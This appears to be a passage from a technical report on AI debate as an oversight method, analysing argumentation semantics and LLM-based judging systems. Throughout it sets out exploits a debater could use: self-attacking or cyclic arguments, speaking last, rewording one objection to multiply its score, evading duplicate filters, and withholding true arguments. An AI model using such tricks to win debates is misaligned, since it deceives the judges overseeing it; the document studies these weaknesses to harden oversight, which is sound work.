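|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and reply attack each other | Undecided | Alice, if one extension is enough; undecided if the claim must be in all | Same as preferred |
| Cycle of three | Undecided | Undecided | No extension, so no verdict |
| Reply that attacks itself | Undecided | Undecided | No extension, so no verdict |

Stable extensions are the easiest to sabotage. If Bob is losing the jury debate, he can add the remark "this sentence is false", which attacks only itself and has nothing to do with the boy. The grounded and preferred extensions are still {A, D, E}, but the graph no longer has a stable extension. A program that accepts every argument that belongs to all stable extensions would then accept every argument on both sides, because the condition is trivially true when there are no stable extensions. Banning self-attacking arguments would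 not be enough, because Bob could get the same result with three irrelevant arguments that attack each other in a cycle.

The designer still has to decide who wins an undecided debate. If the win goes to the challenger, Bob can win by contradicting whatever Alice says. For example, she says that Alaska is the better destination, he says that it isn't, and the two statements attack each other. This works just as well when she is right, so the protocol loses completeness. Alice can break the tie with another argument that nothing attacks, as the first speaker did by mentioning terrorism, but Bob can contradict that argument too.

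If the defender wins undecided debates, Alice can use the same trick. Suppose her claim is false and Bob has a sound refutation. She denies the refutation, and the denial and the refutation attack each other. Neither is in the grounded extension, so her claim is undecided and she wins, which means the protocol is no longer sound. Requiring the claim to be in at least one preferred extension has the same effect, because her claim and her denial together form one. This rule is still stricter than giving every undecided debate to the defender, since a claim in a cycle of three attacking arguments doesn't win.

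The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Under the law in the film, jurors must acquit unless the trial has convincingly proved the boy guilty, which favours the defence when the evidence is undecided. When an AI system proposes a large code change, favouring the reviewer is probably safer, because rejecting a good change usually does less harm than running a bad one.

### Argument games

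An argument game reaches the same verdict through a contest between two players, instead of having one program examine the whole graph. The proponent puts forward the claim, the opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the attacker, and so on, with each move taken from the graph. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes a version in which players can go back and attack earlier moves, so the game grows into a tree. A move that nobody has answered is winning. Any other move is winning only if all the attacks on it are losing. The status of the original claim is found by working up from the ends of the tree.

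The rules on repetition determine which semantics the game matches. Suppose a and b attack each other. The proponent plays a, the opponent plays b, the proponent plays a again, and without a further rule the game never ends. If the proponent may not repeat an argument within the same line of play, she runs out of moves and loses. This matches the grounded extension, which contains neither argument. If instead the opponent may not repeat an argument, he runs out of moves first and the proponent wins, which matches the preferred semantics. That version also needs a rule against the proponent using the opponent's arguments, or she could win in a cycle of three arguments by contradicting herself.

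*Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Caminada, 2009) treats such games as proof procedures, which test one argument without first working out a whole extension. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2020) expresses the winning conditions in terms of strategies. For both grounded and preferred extensions, the proponent must have exactly one reply to every attack. For the grounded extension, every line of play must also end. For a preferred extension, lines may go on forever, but no argument may appear on both sides.

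The central theorem is that the proponent can force a win exactly when the semantics accepts the claim. *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* (Caminada and Podlaszewski) proves one version, that an argument is in the grounded extension if and only if the proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

The proof for a finite graph and the grounded extension numbers each accepted argument by the round in which the calculation first accepted it. In the jury example, D and E are numbered 1 and A is numbered 2. If the proponent plays an argument numbered k and the opponent attacks it, some argument with a lower number must attack the opponent's argument, because otherwise the calculation would not have accepted the proponent's argument in round k. The proponent replies with that lower-numbered argument. Her numbers fall with every reply, so within k moves she plays an argument that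 nothing attacks, and the opponent cannot reply.

In the other direction, suppose she has a strategy under which every line ends with an argument of hers that has no attackers. The first round of the calculation accepts all of these final arguments. They defend the arguments she played just before them, so the calculation accepts those next, and it continues back through her earlier arguments until it accepts her claim.

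The theorem guarantees that the proponent can win, but she can still lose by choosing the wrong reply. In an example from Jha and colleagues, an argument d attacks her claim c, and she may reply with e or f. These two attack each other, and g attacks f. If she replies with f, the opponent plays g, which nothing attacks, and she loses even though c is in the grounded extension. If she replies with e, the opponent can only answer with f, and she wins by playing g. She could also answer f by playing e again, but the players would then keep repeating e and f. That is enough to show that c is in a preferred extension, but not that it is in the grounded one.

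Modgil states the same assumption for dialogues between agents. A dialogue's outcome matches the semantics if the players are "logically perfect", meaning they make every legal argument they could construct from what has been said. Debaters in training will miss some of these arguments, so a wrong verdict may simply mean that one of them played badly.

### Building the graph during the debate

An argument game is played on an existing graph, but AI debaters have to build the graph as they talk. Fan and Toni show how two agents can do this using assumption-based argumentation, which represents the internal structure of arguments that Dung treats as single points. An argument in this system is a chain of rules that leads from assumptions to a conclusion. An agent attacks it by building another argument whose conclusion contradicts one of those assumptions.

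An agent can make five kinds of statement: the claim under debate, a rule, an assumption, the contrary of an assumption, or a pass. In the jury dialogue, one juror says that the boy is guilty if witness 1 is believable. The other adds the assumption that witness 1 is believable. The first juror then states the contrary of this assumption and argues for that contrary, using the conflict between the two witnesses. The case takes fourteen statements, after which both jurors pass. Both jurors supply material for both sides. They can do this because "proponent" and "opponent" are roles in the graph and need not belong to different speakers.

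The protocol has two main parts. A legal-move function takes the dialogue so far and returns the statements an agent may make next. For example, it can require each statement to build on an earlier one, or require the agents to finish an argument before either attacks it. An outcome function takes a dialogue and returns true or false, so it serves as a judging rule.

Fan and Toni's "last-word" outcome function returns true only if the proponent's side has a complete case and has met every complete attack with a complete counterattack. An attack that has a gap doesn't count. The "conflict-free" function also bars the proponent's side from relying on any assumption it has attacked elsewhere. For instance, Alice could not dismiss witness 2 as unreliable and also defend the boy with an argument that assumes witness 2 is reliable.

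They then prove that if the agents stick to one way of defending the claim and the dialogue passes both tests, the claim is in the grounded extension of the graph that the agents have built. If the rules also stop an argument from attacking the same assumption repeatedly, the theorem guarantees only that the claim belongs to some admissible set. As in argument games, the guarantee is weaker because the restriction means the dialogue can stop and the proponent can win even when two arguments attack each other. Without it, such a dialogue would go on for ever and never pass. Fan and Toni extend the results to dialogues that explore several defences at once, where only one defence needs to succeed.

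Fan and Toni call these results soundness theorems, by which they mean that a successful claim is acceptable in the graph that the agents built. In AI debate, soundness means that an honest opponent can beat a false claim, which the theorems don't address. Fan and Toni point out that an agent may use "made-up" rules that it doesn't believe. Their completeness check also doesn't force agents to reveal everything they know, so an agent can hide an argument that would hurt its case.

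### How one missing attack can reverse the verdict

The jury example shows how much the winner depends on which attacks the graph includes. Argument D is that witness 1 is not believable because witness 2 contradicts witness 1. Argument E is that witness 2 has poor eyesight. A juror could reasonably object that if witness 2 couldn't see properly, witness 2's account is no reason to doubt witness 1, so E should attack D as well as C.

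With this attack added, F(∅) is {E}, because D now has an attacker. F({E}) is {B, E}, because E defends B against D. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {B, E} and the verdict is guilty. The five arguments are the same as before, and each verdict is correct for its graph. The calculation can't show which graph is right, because that depends on what the witnesses could see.

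In Fan and Toni's version, nobody could have made the objection. The contradiction between the witnesses enters the dialogue as a fact, with no assumption behind it, and agents can attack only assumptions. A debater can exploit this by stating a doubtful claim as a fact, which leaves the opponent with no legal reply.

Dauphin and Satoh use dialogue games to list the smallest sets of attacks whose removal would make a given argument acceptable under the preferred semantics. In the changed jury graph, removing either E's attack on D or B's attack on A is enough. A judge with little time could examine those two attacks first. A dishonest debater could use the same list to decide which attack to dispute.

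### Why the last speaker wins a chain of attacks

The simplest debate is a chain. Alice makes a claim, a₁. Bob attacks it with a₂, Alice attacks a₂ with a₃, and each new argument attacks only the one before it. If the chain stops after n arguments, a₁ is accepted exactly when n is odd.

The proof works backward from the end of the chain. Nothing attacks the final argument, aₙ, so it is accepted under the grounded semantics. aₙ attacks aₙ₋₁, so aₙ₋₁ is rejected. The only attacker of aₙ₋₂ is aₙ₋₁, which has been rejected, so aₙ₋₂ is accepted. The verdicts alternate back to a₁, so an argument is accepted exactly when it is an even number of steps from aₙ. Since a₁ is n − 1 steps from aₙ, it is accepted exactly when n is odd. The chain has no cycles, so the preferred and stable semantics give the same answer.

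Alice makes the odd-numbered arguments and Bob makes the even-numbered ones. If the debaters can always find something to say against the previous argument, whoever speaks last wins, so the verdict depends only on the number of turns. Bob wins every debate with four turns, and Alice wins every debate with five. This exploit is purely structural, because the proof doesn't depend on the content of the arguments. Letting the debate go on forever doesn't help, because in an endless chain the grounded extension is empty and there are two preferred extensions, one with all of Alice's arguments and one with all of Bob's.

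Dung describes the same pattern by saying that an argument an odd number of steps from the claim indirectly attacks it, and one an even number of steps away indirectly defends it. In a graph with branches, an argument can do both, and Dung calls such an argument controversial. In the changed jury graph, E defends A by attacking C, but it also indirectly attacks A by attacking D, which defends A against B. When a graph contains controversial arguments, counting steps is not enough to determine the verdict, so the full calculation is necessary.

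Branches also make speaking last more useful to the challenger than to the defender. If Bob speaks last, he needs only one new attack on Alice's claim to win, however well she has answered his earlier ones. If Alice speaks last, she has to answer every attack that still threatens her claim, and she loses if Bob has left more of these than she can answer in one turn.

### Deciding which attacks count

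The parity result assumes that every attack a debater makes goes into the graph. An obvious repair is to let the judge refuse attacks that don't work. The earlier debate about the sum of eight numbers, for example, forms a chain of four arguments: Bob's total, Alice's objection to his figure for the second half, the two pairs he gives to support that figure, and her reply that 8 and 11 make 19. With four arguments, Bob's claim fails. If he has another turn, he can say that 8 and 11 make 22. The chain then has five arguments, and he wins by the calculation. A judge who can check the sum will refuse the fifth argument, which leaves four, and Alice wins again.

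The judge should apply this test only to attacks at the end of the chain, refusing those he can see are wrong, and let the calculation deal with the earlier ones. He can't add four numbers, so he can't confirm Alice's first objection directly. If he refused it for that reason, nothing would be left attacking Bob's 72. This approach works for sums because every dispute can end with an addition he can check. If a debate stops before that point, he has to guess which of the last statements is true.

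A more flexible version of this repair uses preferences between arguments. Modgil explains that an attack can be made to count only if its target is not strictly preferable to the attacker. The preference might reflect how reliable the sources are, how certain the premises are, or, in legal arguments, which law is more recent. Bob could then no longer defeat a well-supported claim with a weak objection, even if nobody had time to answer him.

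Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested a current form of this idea by using it to check factual claims against evidence from the web. A model gives each piece of evidence a credibility score, and where two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Every attack goes from a higher score to a lower one, so the graph can't contain a cycle. The program computes the grounded extension and passes the result to a language model, which gives the final answer.

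Han and colleagues found that a final model given only evidence from the grounded extension outperformed a model that answered directly from the retrieved evidence in all six settings. It reached 80.5% accuracy on one set of claims and 87.5% on another. On a third set, however, the final model did better when given all the evidence. The researchers also found that earlier methods of combining language models with argumentation, including some that score each argument's strength, did not improve results consistently.

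These tests are useful evidence about conflicting sources, but nobody in them was trying to win. A debater in training would learn to make its arguments look credible to the model that scores them. Under the same rule, two contradictory pieces of evidence with equal scores don't attack each other, so the grounded extension can accept both.

The other repair is to require grounds for every attack and let the opponent attack those grounds. In the dialogues that Modgil describes, a debater can ask why a premise is true, and the question counts as an attack until the other side answers it with an argument. Bob can't then rely on an unsupported assertion, because Alice can ask him to justify it. Fan and Toni ignore attacks that the agents haven't finished, and they require every assumption to have a contrary so that an opponent can attack it. To close the loophole in the jury example, a designer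 could require agents to present doubtful facts as assumptions. The poor eyesight of witness 2 could then count against D.

But if debaters can attack all grounds, every argument has a possible reply, so the last speaker always wins. The right to ask "why?" makes winning even easier, since Bob can use his final turn to question any of Alice's premises when she has no turn left to answer. The designer could ignore questions asked in the final turn, but then an unsupported assertion made just before it would stand. Requiring grounds therefore helps only if the demand for them stops at statements the judge can check, as it does with the sum of 8 and 11. In the jury room, it would have to stop at something like a record of witness 2's eye test.

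## Scoring arguments by strength when language models build the graph

Under the grounded and preferred semantics, one unanswered objection defeats a claim, however weak the objection is. A graded semantics instead gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1. Each argument starts from a base score, which measures how good it is on its own. Attacking arguments lower its strength and supporting arguments raise it, and a weak attacker lowers it less than a strong one. Researchers use the term "quantitative bipolar argumentation framework" for a graph with base scores, attacks and supports.

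Since 2025, several groups have used language models to build such graphs from text. The judging rule then consists of a formula and a series of decisions by a language model, and a debater can try to exploit either.

### The DF-QuAD formulas

Many of these systems use DF-QuAD, a graded semantics that Rago, Toni and colleagues published in 2016. Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MArgE*, restate its definition, which has two steps. The first step combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of an argument's attackers into one number:

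vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

The same formula combines the supporters into vₛ. Either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. The second step adjusts the argument's base score, b:

- If vₐ is at least as large as vₛ, the strength is b − b(vₐ − vₛ).
- If vₛ is larger, the strength is b + (1 − b)(vₛ − vₐ).

Suppose Alice claims that Alaska is the better destination, with a base score of 0.5. She supports this by saying that the traveller loves glaciers (0.8), and Bob objects that the flights are expensive (0.6). The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. If Alice replies that the traveller has a discount (0.5), the strength of Bob's objection falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and that of her claim rises to 0.75. The program starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim.

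A judging rule also needs a threshold. ArgLLM, a 2025 method that several of these systems build on, accepts a claim if its strength is at least 0.5.

Graded strengths change the outcome of a chain where each argument attacks the one before it. If every base score is 0.5, Alice's claim starts at a strength of 0.5. Bob's attack lowers it to 0.25, Alice's reply raises it to 0.375, and Bob's next attack lowers it to 0.3125. The values approach one third, so speaking last matters less as the chain grows. But Alice's replies can never bring her claim back to 0.5, because they weaken Bob's objection without removing it. With a threshold of 0.5, Bob wins by making any objection, unless Alice also gives arguments in support of her claim.

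### One objection in three wordings

DF-QuAD treats every attacker as a separate reason. Bob can therefore say that the flights are expensive, that the airfare would use up the budget, and that the traveller can't afford to get there. If these enter the graph as three arguments, DF-QuAD counts them as three objections, even though they all make the same point.

The table shows the strength of Alice's claim when all base scores are 0.5 and she has no supporters. It also covers quadratic energy, another common graded semantics, and uses Han and colleagues' formulas for both.

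| Wordings of Bob's objection | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.0625 | 0.154 |

Under DF-QuAD, each new wording of the objection halves the strength of Alice's claim. Quadratic energy adds up the strengths of the attackers before it adjusts the base score. The original objection then lowers the claim's strength by 0.1, and repeating it in new words lowers it by another 0.15.

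Answering the objection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Alice has one good reply that applies to all three wordings. Under the grounded semantics, the reply defeats all of them. Under DF-QuAD, it only lowers each of them from 0.5 to 0.25, so her claim ends up at 0.5 × 0.75³, or about 0.21. That is lower than the 0.25 she would get if she faced a single objection and never answered it.

Alice can use the same trick with her supporting arguments. If all base scores are 0.5 and every argument bears directly on the claim, the side with more arguments wins. Unequal scores make the exploit harder but don't prevent it. For example, if Alice has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.8, Bob's objection at 0.5 leaves her claim at 0.65. If Bob submits two wordings of that objection, her claim falls to 0.525, and with three it falls to about 0.46, below the threshold.

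*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out that once an attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers make no difference to the combined value. This stops debaters from gaining by repeating an attack, but it also keeps new objections from counting. Bob then has a reason to seek a perfect score for one argument instead of repeating it. If he gets it, all of Alice's supporting arguments together can at most bring her claim back to its base score.

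### Merging duplicates and other repairs

The most direct fix is to merge arguments that mean the same thing. In MArgE, three small language models separately write arguments for and against a claim. Another model turns each argument into a list of numbers, so that arguments with similar meanings get similar lists. MArgE then merges two arguments from different models if their lists are more similar than a set threshold.

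Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, filter out repetition before it enters the graph. They found that discussions among several models often produce near-duplicates, which push argument strengths towards their limits. Their filter first drops any new argument too similar to one on the level above. It then compares the remaining arguments with the others attached to the same point and keeps only those that differ enough.

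These filters were designed for models that repeat each other by accident. A debater in training has a reason to repeat itself on purpose, and it could learn to reword an objection just enough to fall below the similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these repeats, but it would also merge distinct objections.

The similarity filter can also treat a contradiction as a repetition. "The second half adds up to 39" and "the second half adds up to 36" contradict each other but share nearly all their words, so a filter that compares new arguments with the level above might drop the correction. Bob could try to exploit this by wording a false claim so that the obvious reply sounds almost the same.

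A second repair is to change the formula so that only the strongest attacker counts. Three wordings of the same objection would then leave Alice's claim at 0.25, just as one would. But three independent objections would also count as one, so an honest debater with several moderately good reasons would lose to an opponent with one slightly better reason.

The designer can also limit how many arguments each debater gets. Han and colleagues do this in Qnt-Arg, their method for debates, by having a language model write one main argument for each speaker. A speaker who makes the same point three times therefore doesn't add arguments at the first level. The drawback is that the model has to choose each speaker's main argument.

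### From the transcript to the verdict

Turning a debate into a verdict takes four steps:

1. Split the transcript into separate arguments.
2. Decide which arguments attack or support which.
3. Give each argument a base score.
4. Compute the strength of the claim and compare it with the threshold.

In most of these systems, a language model makes the decisions in the first three steps. The fourth step is a calculation, but the designer has to choose the formula, the threshold and the claim's own base score.

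A debater gains by writing many short sentences if the model treats each one as an argument, or by hiding a weak point inside a strong one if the model looks for one main argument. The model may also add arguments that no debater made, as in Qnt-Arg, where it can develop further reasons from its own knowledge. An honest debater could then lose because of an objection she never had a chance to answer.

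Mistakes in the second step can change a claim's score a lot. With base scores of 0.5, one attacker lowers a claim to 0.25, while one supporter raises it to 0.75. If Alice has to admit that the flights are expensive, she could say that Alaska is so popular that airlines can charge a premium. If the model labels this statement as support, her concession raises the score of the claim she is defending.

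Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested how well language models follow these relations. They took debates that already had graphs, removed the attacks and supports, and asked the models to rank the arguments by strength, given only the arguments in order. They compared these rankings with those of QuAD, the semantics from which DF-QuAD developed, with every base score set to 0.5.

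The material was 19 short debates from DebatePedia, an online collection of arguments for and against various positions, and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, with 325 arguments and 303 relations in total. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. A rank correlation of 1 means that a model put the arguments in the same order as QuAD, and 0 means that there was no relationship between the two orders.

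The average correlation was 0.11 on both sets with a plain instruction. It rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play with three worked examples that included the relations and the reasoning. Long debates were harder, with a best average of 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments and 0.33 for the act with 39.

Newer models would probably match QuAD's rankings more closely, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better judges. QuAD with equal base scores ignores the content of the arguments, so a model that ranked an argument lower because it was false could have a lower correlation with QuAD.

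### Who sets the base scores

Systems differ most in the third step. In ArgLLM, the model that writes the arguments also scores them. Ng and colleagues use a separate model, GPT-4o mini, to give each argument one of seven labels, from "certain" to "uncertain", based on how relevant, factual and ambiguous it is. The program then converts the label into a number.

When a language model scores the arguments, a debater gains by writing whatever that model rates highly. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), two models graded how well nine models defended their answers to moral dilemmas. The graders agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, but the dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so this agreement doesn't show that the graders can identify correct answers. Failed defences tended to contain more hedging, possibly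 because a model with a weak case hedges more. But if hedging itself lowers the score, training would teach debaters to stop admitting doubt, which would hurt the honest debater most.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, trained the scoring model instead of relying on its initial scores. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote arguments for and against each claim, another model scored them, and DF-QuAD computed the claim's strength. Claims with a strength of at most one third were labelled false, those with at least two thirds true, and the rest uncertain. Training adjusted the scoring model's parameters to move the computed strength closer to the right answer.

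On a test set of 750 claims, setting every base score to 0.5 gave 55.5% accuracy. Since each argument bore directly on the claim, the verdicts in this setup depended only on how many arguments each side had. Asking Qwen3-8B for scores improved accuracy only to 58.5%. The best trained scorer reached 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to give the label directly. On a second set of 1,746 real-world claims, the same trained scorer reached 46.0% balanced accuracy, which weights the three labels equally, while the best direct method reached 48.5%.

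A scorer can give more accurate verdicts and still be worse at judging individual arguments. The researchers also gave the scorers sets of arguments written in order of declining quality. The untrained scorer's ranking correlated at 0.878 with that order, compared with 0.709 for the scorer with the highest accuracy on the first test set. Poor arguments can therefore get high scores even when the verdicts are usually right, and a debater could learn which poor arguments score well.

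Extra training objectives improved this by penalising the scorer for ranking arguments in the wrong order and for giving different scores to paraphrases. With both penalties, one version reached a ranking correlation of 0.944, and the variance in scores between paraphrases fell from 0.013 to 0.005. A debater then gains less by searching for the wording that scores best. However, three paraphrases with identical scores still count as three arguments, so the training doesn't prevent the duplication exploit.

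### How much the calculation adds

Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates and discussions, such as whether a reply changed someone's mind online, which side won a formal debate, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia editors decided about an article. The researchers removed any text that gave away the outcome.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments, scored them, and gave each attack and support a weight, which sets how much of an argument's strength carries over to its target. The claim's base score came from Perplexity Decider, a model that reads the debate and returns a probability instead of text. DF-QuAD then adjusted this base score.

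| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, with one level of arguments | 65.69% |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek reads the finished graph and answers | 75.07% |
| Majority of five DeepSeek answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, with two levels of arguments | 78.41% |

Qnt-Arg was the most accurate, but it beat Perplexity Decider by only 1.42 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the first guess with a neutral 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.75%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. Much of the result therefore came from a model's opinion of the whole debate, the kind of judgment the graph was supposed to replace. The graph helped most when this opinion was uncertain. When Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors but introduced 33 new ones.

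In a debate about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the verdict was so close that two rebuttals changed it. The method had to predict whether the side in favour had gained more audience support, and Perplexity Decider put the probability at 0.385. The arguments in the graph raised this to 0.4918 without the two rebuttals and to 0.5261 with them. The side in favour had won, so the rebuttals corrected the verdict. But the result depended on the weights of two arrows, which a language model had set, and a debater who influenced those weights could have reversed it.

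The study also measured something different from what AI debate needs, because the right answer was usually whatever an audience, a court or a group of editors had decided. A method that predicts these decisions perfectly would reward a debater for persuading people, whether or not the debater was right.

Jin and colleagues' system, ARGORA, also lets a model's overall opinion affect the verdict. A language-model judge reads the main arguments and a summary of the discussion, but not the graph. If the judge prefers a different answer with enough confidence, the program looks for an arrow whose removal would make that answer win, and it may then change the verdict. Jin and colleagues found that when the models had initially disagreed, ARGORA corrected more errors than it introduced. However, it also gives debaters a second way to win, because they can persuade the judge and let the program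 find an arrow to remove.

### A separate adjudicator for each exchange

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system in which a model rules on each exchange as the debate goes on. Every agent keeps a written set of claims, evidence and assumptions, each with a strength. Agents challenge parts of each other's positions, and the defender refutes the challenge, concedes or defers.

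A separate adjudicator then scores the challenge and the rebuttal for logic and ethics. It isn't told which worldview each agent has, and it doesn't argue for a position itself. Whichever scores higher by at least a set threshold succeeds, and if the gap is smaller, the exchange is unresolved. The defender must weaken its position if the challenge succeeds, while a successful rebuttal strengthens the part it defended.

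An unresolved exchange only adds a note of uncertainty, which doesn't affect the arguments' strengths. A debater can therefore protect a false claim without a good rebuttal, by confusing the issue enough that the adjudicator doesn't clearly prefer the challenge.

CHAL's formula for the strength of an agent's whole position also rewards repetition. By default, it is

average strength of the claims × n / (n + 1),

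where n is the number of claims. A position with one claim can't score above 0.5. If the claim has a strength of 0.8, the position scores 0.4. Stating the same claim in three wordings raises this to 0.6. CHAL even tells the agents how much they would gain by adding another claim. Two rules limit the exploit: a claim can't be stronger than its weakest support, and every new claim gives the opponent another target. But three wordings can rest on the same piece of evidence.

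Giovannelli and Kent used OpenAI's o4-mini for all the agents and the adjudicator. In their main experiment, an empiricist agent debated an agent that believed in the supernatural about whether free will exists. Each setup had ten debates of five rounds. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic or weighed both logic and ethics. When the adjudicator scored only ethics, using a duty-based system, the other agent did better with similar arguments.

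The researchers chose questions without known answers, so the experiment can't show whether the adjudicator favours the truth. It does show that a separate adjudicator can fail to be neutral even when it has no position in the debate. Debaters trained under it would learn to argue in whatever way its standard favours.

### Leaving only the translation to the model

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. A conventional program builds the arguments and attacks from a list of facts, assumptions and rules, then applies the grounded semantics to label each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. The language model answers questions about the case and translates plain English into formal rules, but it can't change a label.

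When a user describes a new rule, the model proposes a translation into formal notation. The program rejects proposals with formal mistakes, and a second model call checks the translation against the request. The user then sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and must approve it before it takes effect. One built-in example is a real court case about who owned a valuable baseball. Its 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks.

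If debaters used such a tool, they couldn't win by impressing a scoring model, because the tool doesn't have one. They would also gain nothing by wording an objection three ways if one reply defeated all three. They could mainly exploit the translation. Bowers and colleagues note that the same request can have several valid translations and two runs may produce different ones. A debater who approved its own translations would choose the most favourable, so the judge would have to approve them instead. But comparing a sentence with a rule is usually easier than deciding who is right about the topic.

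ABDA-NL also uses preferences between arguments to stop weak attacks, and debaters can exploit this too. The preferences can block an argument for the opposite conclusion, but never an argument that the other side's rule doesn't apply in this case. For instance, under one rule in the baseball case, a man who testified that he had control of the ball normally did have control. A debater with weak evidence against him should argue that his testimony is an exception to the rule, rather than that he didn't have control.

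### None of these systems faced debaters trained to win

None of these studies trained debaters to win against the computed verdict. Han and colleagues used existing debates, and Giovannelli and Kent gave their agents instructions but didn't train them. ABDA-NL is a demonstration for people exploring a case. Ng and colleagues suggest that their scoring model could mark down arguments from a misleading agent, but leave this to future work. The accuracy figures therefore don't show that any of these rules can resist exploitation.

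*ArgGYM* (2026) also used formal argumentation as a source of rewards, training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The share of new problems the model solved rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Unlike a debater, the model had no opponent to beat and nothing to gain from a false conclusion, because it earned its reward by solving the problem correctly.

Freedman and colleagues came closest to training under a computed verdict. They trained both the scoring model and the model that writes the arguments. The argument-writing model wrote both sides of each debate and received the full reward when the DF-QuAD verdict matched the right answer. With untrained scoring, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1% on the first test set and from 40.6% to 42.6% on the second.

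The model can earn even this reward without good arguments. It may write any number of arguments on either side, so if it can guess the answer, it can write more arguments for that answer. In this experiment, the trick works only when the guess is right, but a debater rewarded for winning could use it just as well to defend a wrong answer.

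## Winning by choosing which arguments to reveal

A computed verdict depends only on the arguments the debaters present. A debater can therefore win by choosing which arguments to reveal, without saying anything false, so a judge who checks every statement may find nothing wrong.

Researchers call the study of this choice strategic argumentation. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, describes a simple version of the game:

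- Each player has a private stock of arguments that the other can't see.
- The players take turns to move one or more arguments from their private stocks into a public graph.
- At the end of a turn, the graph must give the verdict that the player wants.
- A player who can't achieve this loses.

Players may add several arguments at once because a limit of one can make the player with the better case lose. In Maher's example, Bob has made two separate attacks on Alice's claim, and she has answered both. He then plays one argument that defeats both answers. Alice has another answer to each attack, and Bob can't counter either. She wins if she can play both, but if she can play only one, the other attack stands and she loses. A tight length limit on each turn could have the same effect in an AI debate.

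### A true argument that loses the debate

A statement can give the opponent a new objection. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a courtroom dialogue. The prosecutor has found the suspect's ID card near the crime scene, and the suspect says that someone stole it. Later he says that he was in another building at the time of the murder. This lets the prosecutor reply that nobody can enter that building without an ID card, so nobody can have stolen his.

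In their version of the game, the players hold rules of the form "if this, then normally that" and chain them into arguments. One of their small examples fits the holiday debate. Alice says that Alaska would make a good holiday. Both debaters know that Alaska has glaciers, that the traveller teaches at a certain school, and that the traveller is miserable without daylight. Alice also has three private rules:

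- If a place has glaciers, it makes a good holiday.
- If someone teaches at that school, they can travel only in January.
- If the trip is in January, hotels are cheap, so Alaska makes a good holiday.

Bob has two:

- If the trip is in January, there will be very little daylight.
- If there is very little daylight and the traveller is miserable without it, Alaska doesn't make a good holiday.

Suppose Bob wins if he can stop Alice from proving her claim. When two rules lead to opposite conclusions and neither rule has priority, neither conclusion follows in this logic. If Alice mentions only the glaciers, Bob has no reply, because he doesn't know that the trip would be in January. Her argument about cheap hotels would tell him that, and he could then stop her proof. She wins by withholding a true argument, although the claim would have been undecided if both debaters had revealed everything.

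Saying as little as possible doesn't always work either. In another of their examples, the opponent already has the missing premise. Suppose Bob has a reason to think the trip will be in January, and Alice has a reason to think it won't. If Alice mentions only the glaciers, Bob can bring up January and the darkness. If she gives her reason at the start, the month is in dispute, so the claim that the trip will be in January is not accepted under the logic, and Bob's objection fails. With another turn, she could wait for him to mention January first. If she has only one turn, she has to guess whether he will.

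### Why the choice is hard to compute

A debater with 30 private arguments can choose from more than a billion sets of them. A program can quickly test any one set by adding it to the public arguments and computing the verdict. But Governatori and colleagues proved that finding a winning set is NP-complete, which means that a fast method that always solved this problem would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

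Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete. An agent has beliefs, obligations and intentions, and its intentions prevent it from meeting one of its obligations. The question is whether it can meet this obligation by giving up some of its intentions, while still meeting all the others. Governatori and colleagues turn this into a debate as follows:

1. Each of the agent's basic intentions becomes a private rule with no conditions, which the player can either play or leave out.
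2. Statements about obligations and intentions become ordinary statements. For example, "the agent is obliged to pay" becomes a single statement that the logic treats like any other.
3. Additional rules reproduce the way beliefs override obligations and obligations override intentions.
4. The blocked obligation becomes the conclusion that the player has to prove.

Choosing which intentions to keep is then the same as choosing which rules to play. The translation takes fewer steps than 32 times the size of the original problem, so a fast way of choosing arguments would also solve the problem about intentions quickly. The result doesn't depend on the details of this logic, and Maher gives the same classification for Dung's graphs under the grounded semantics.

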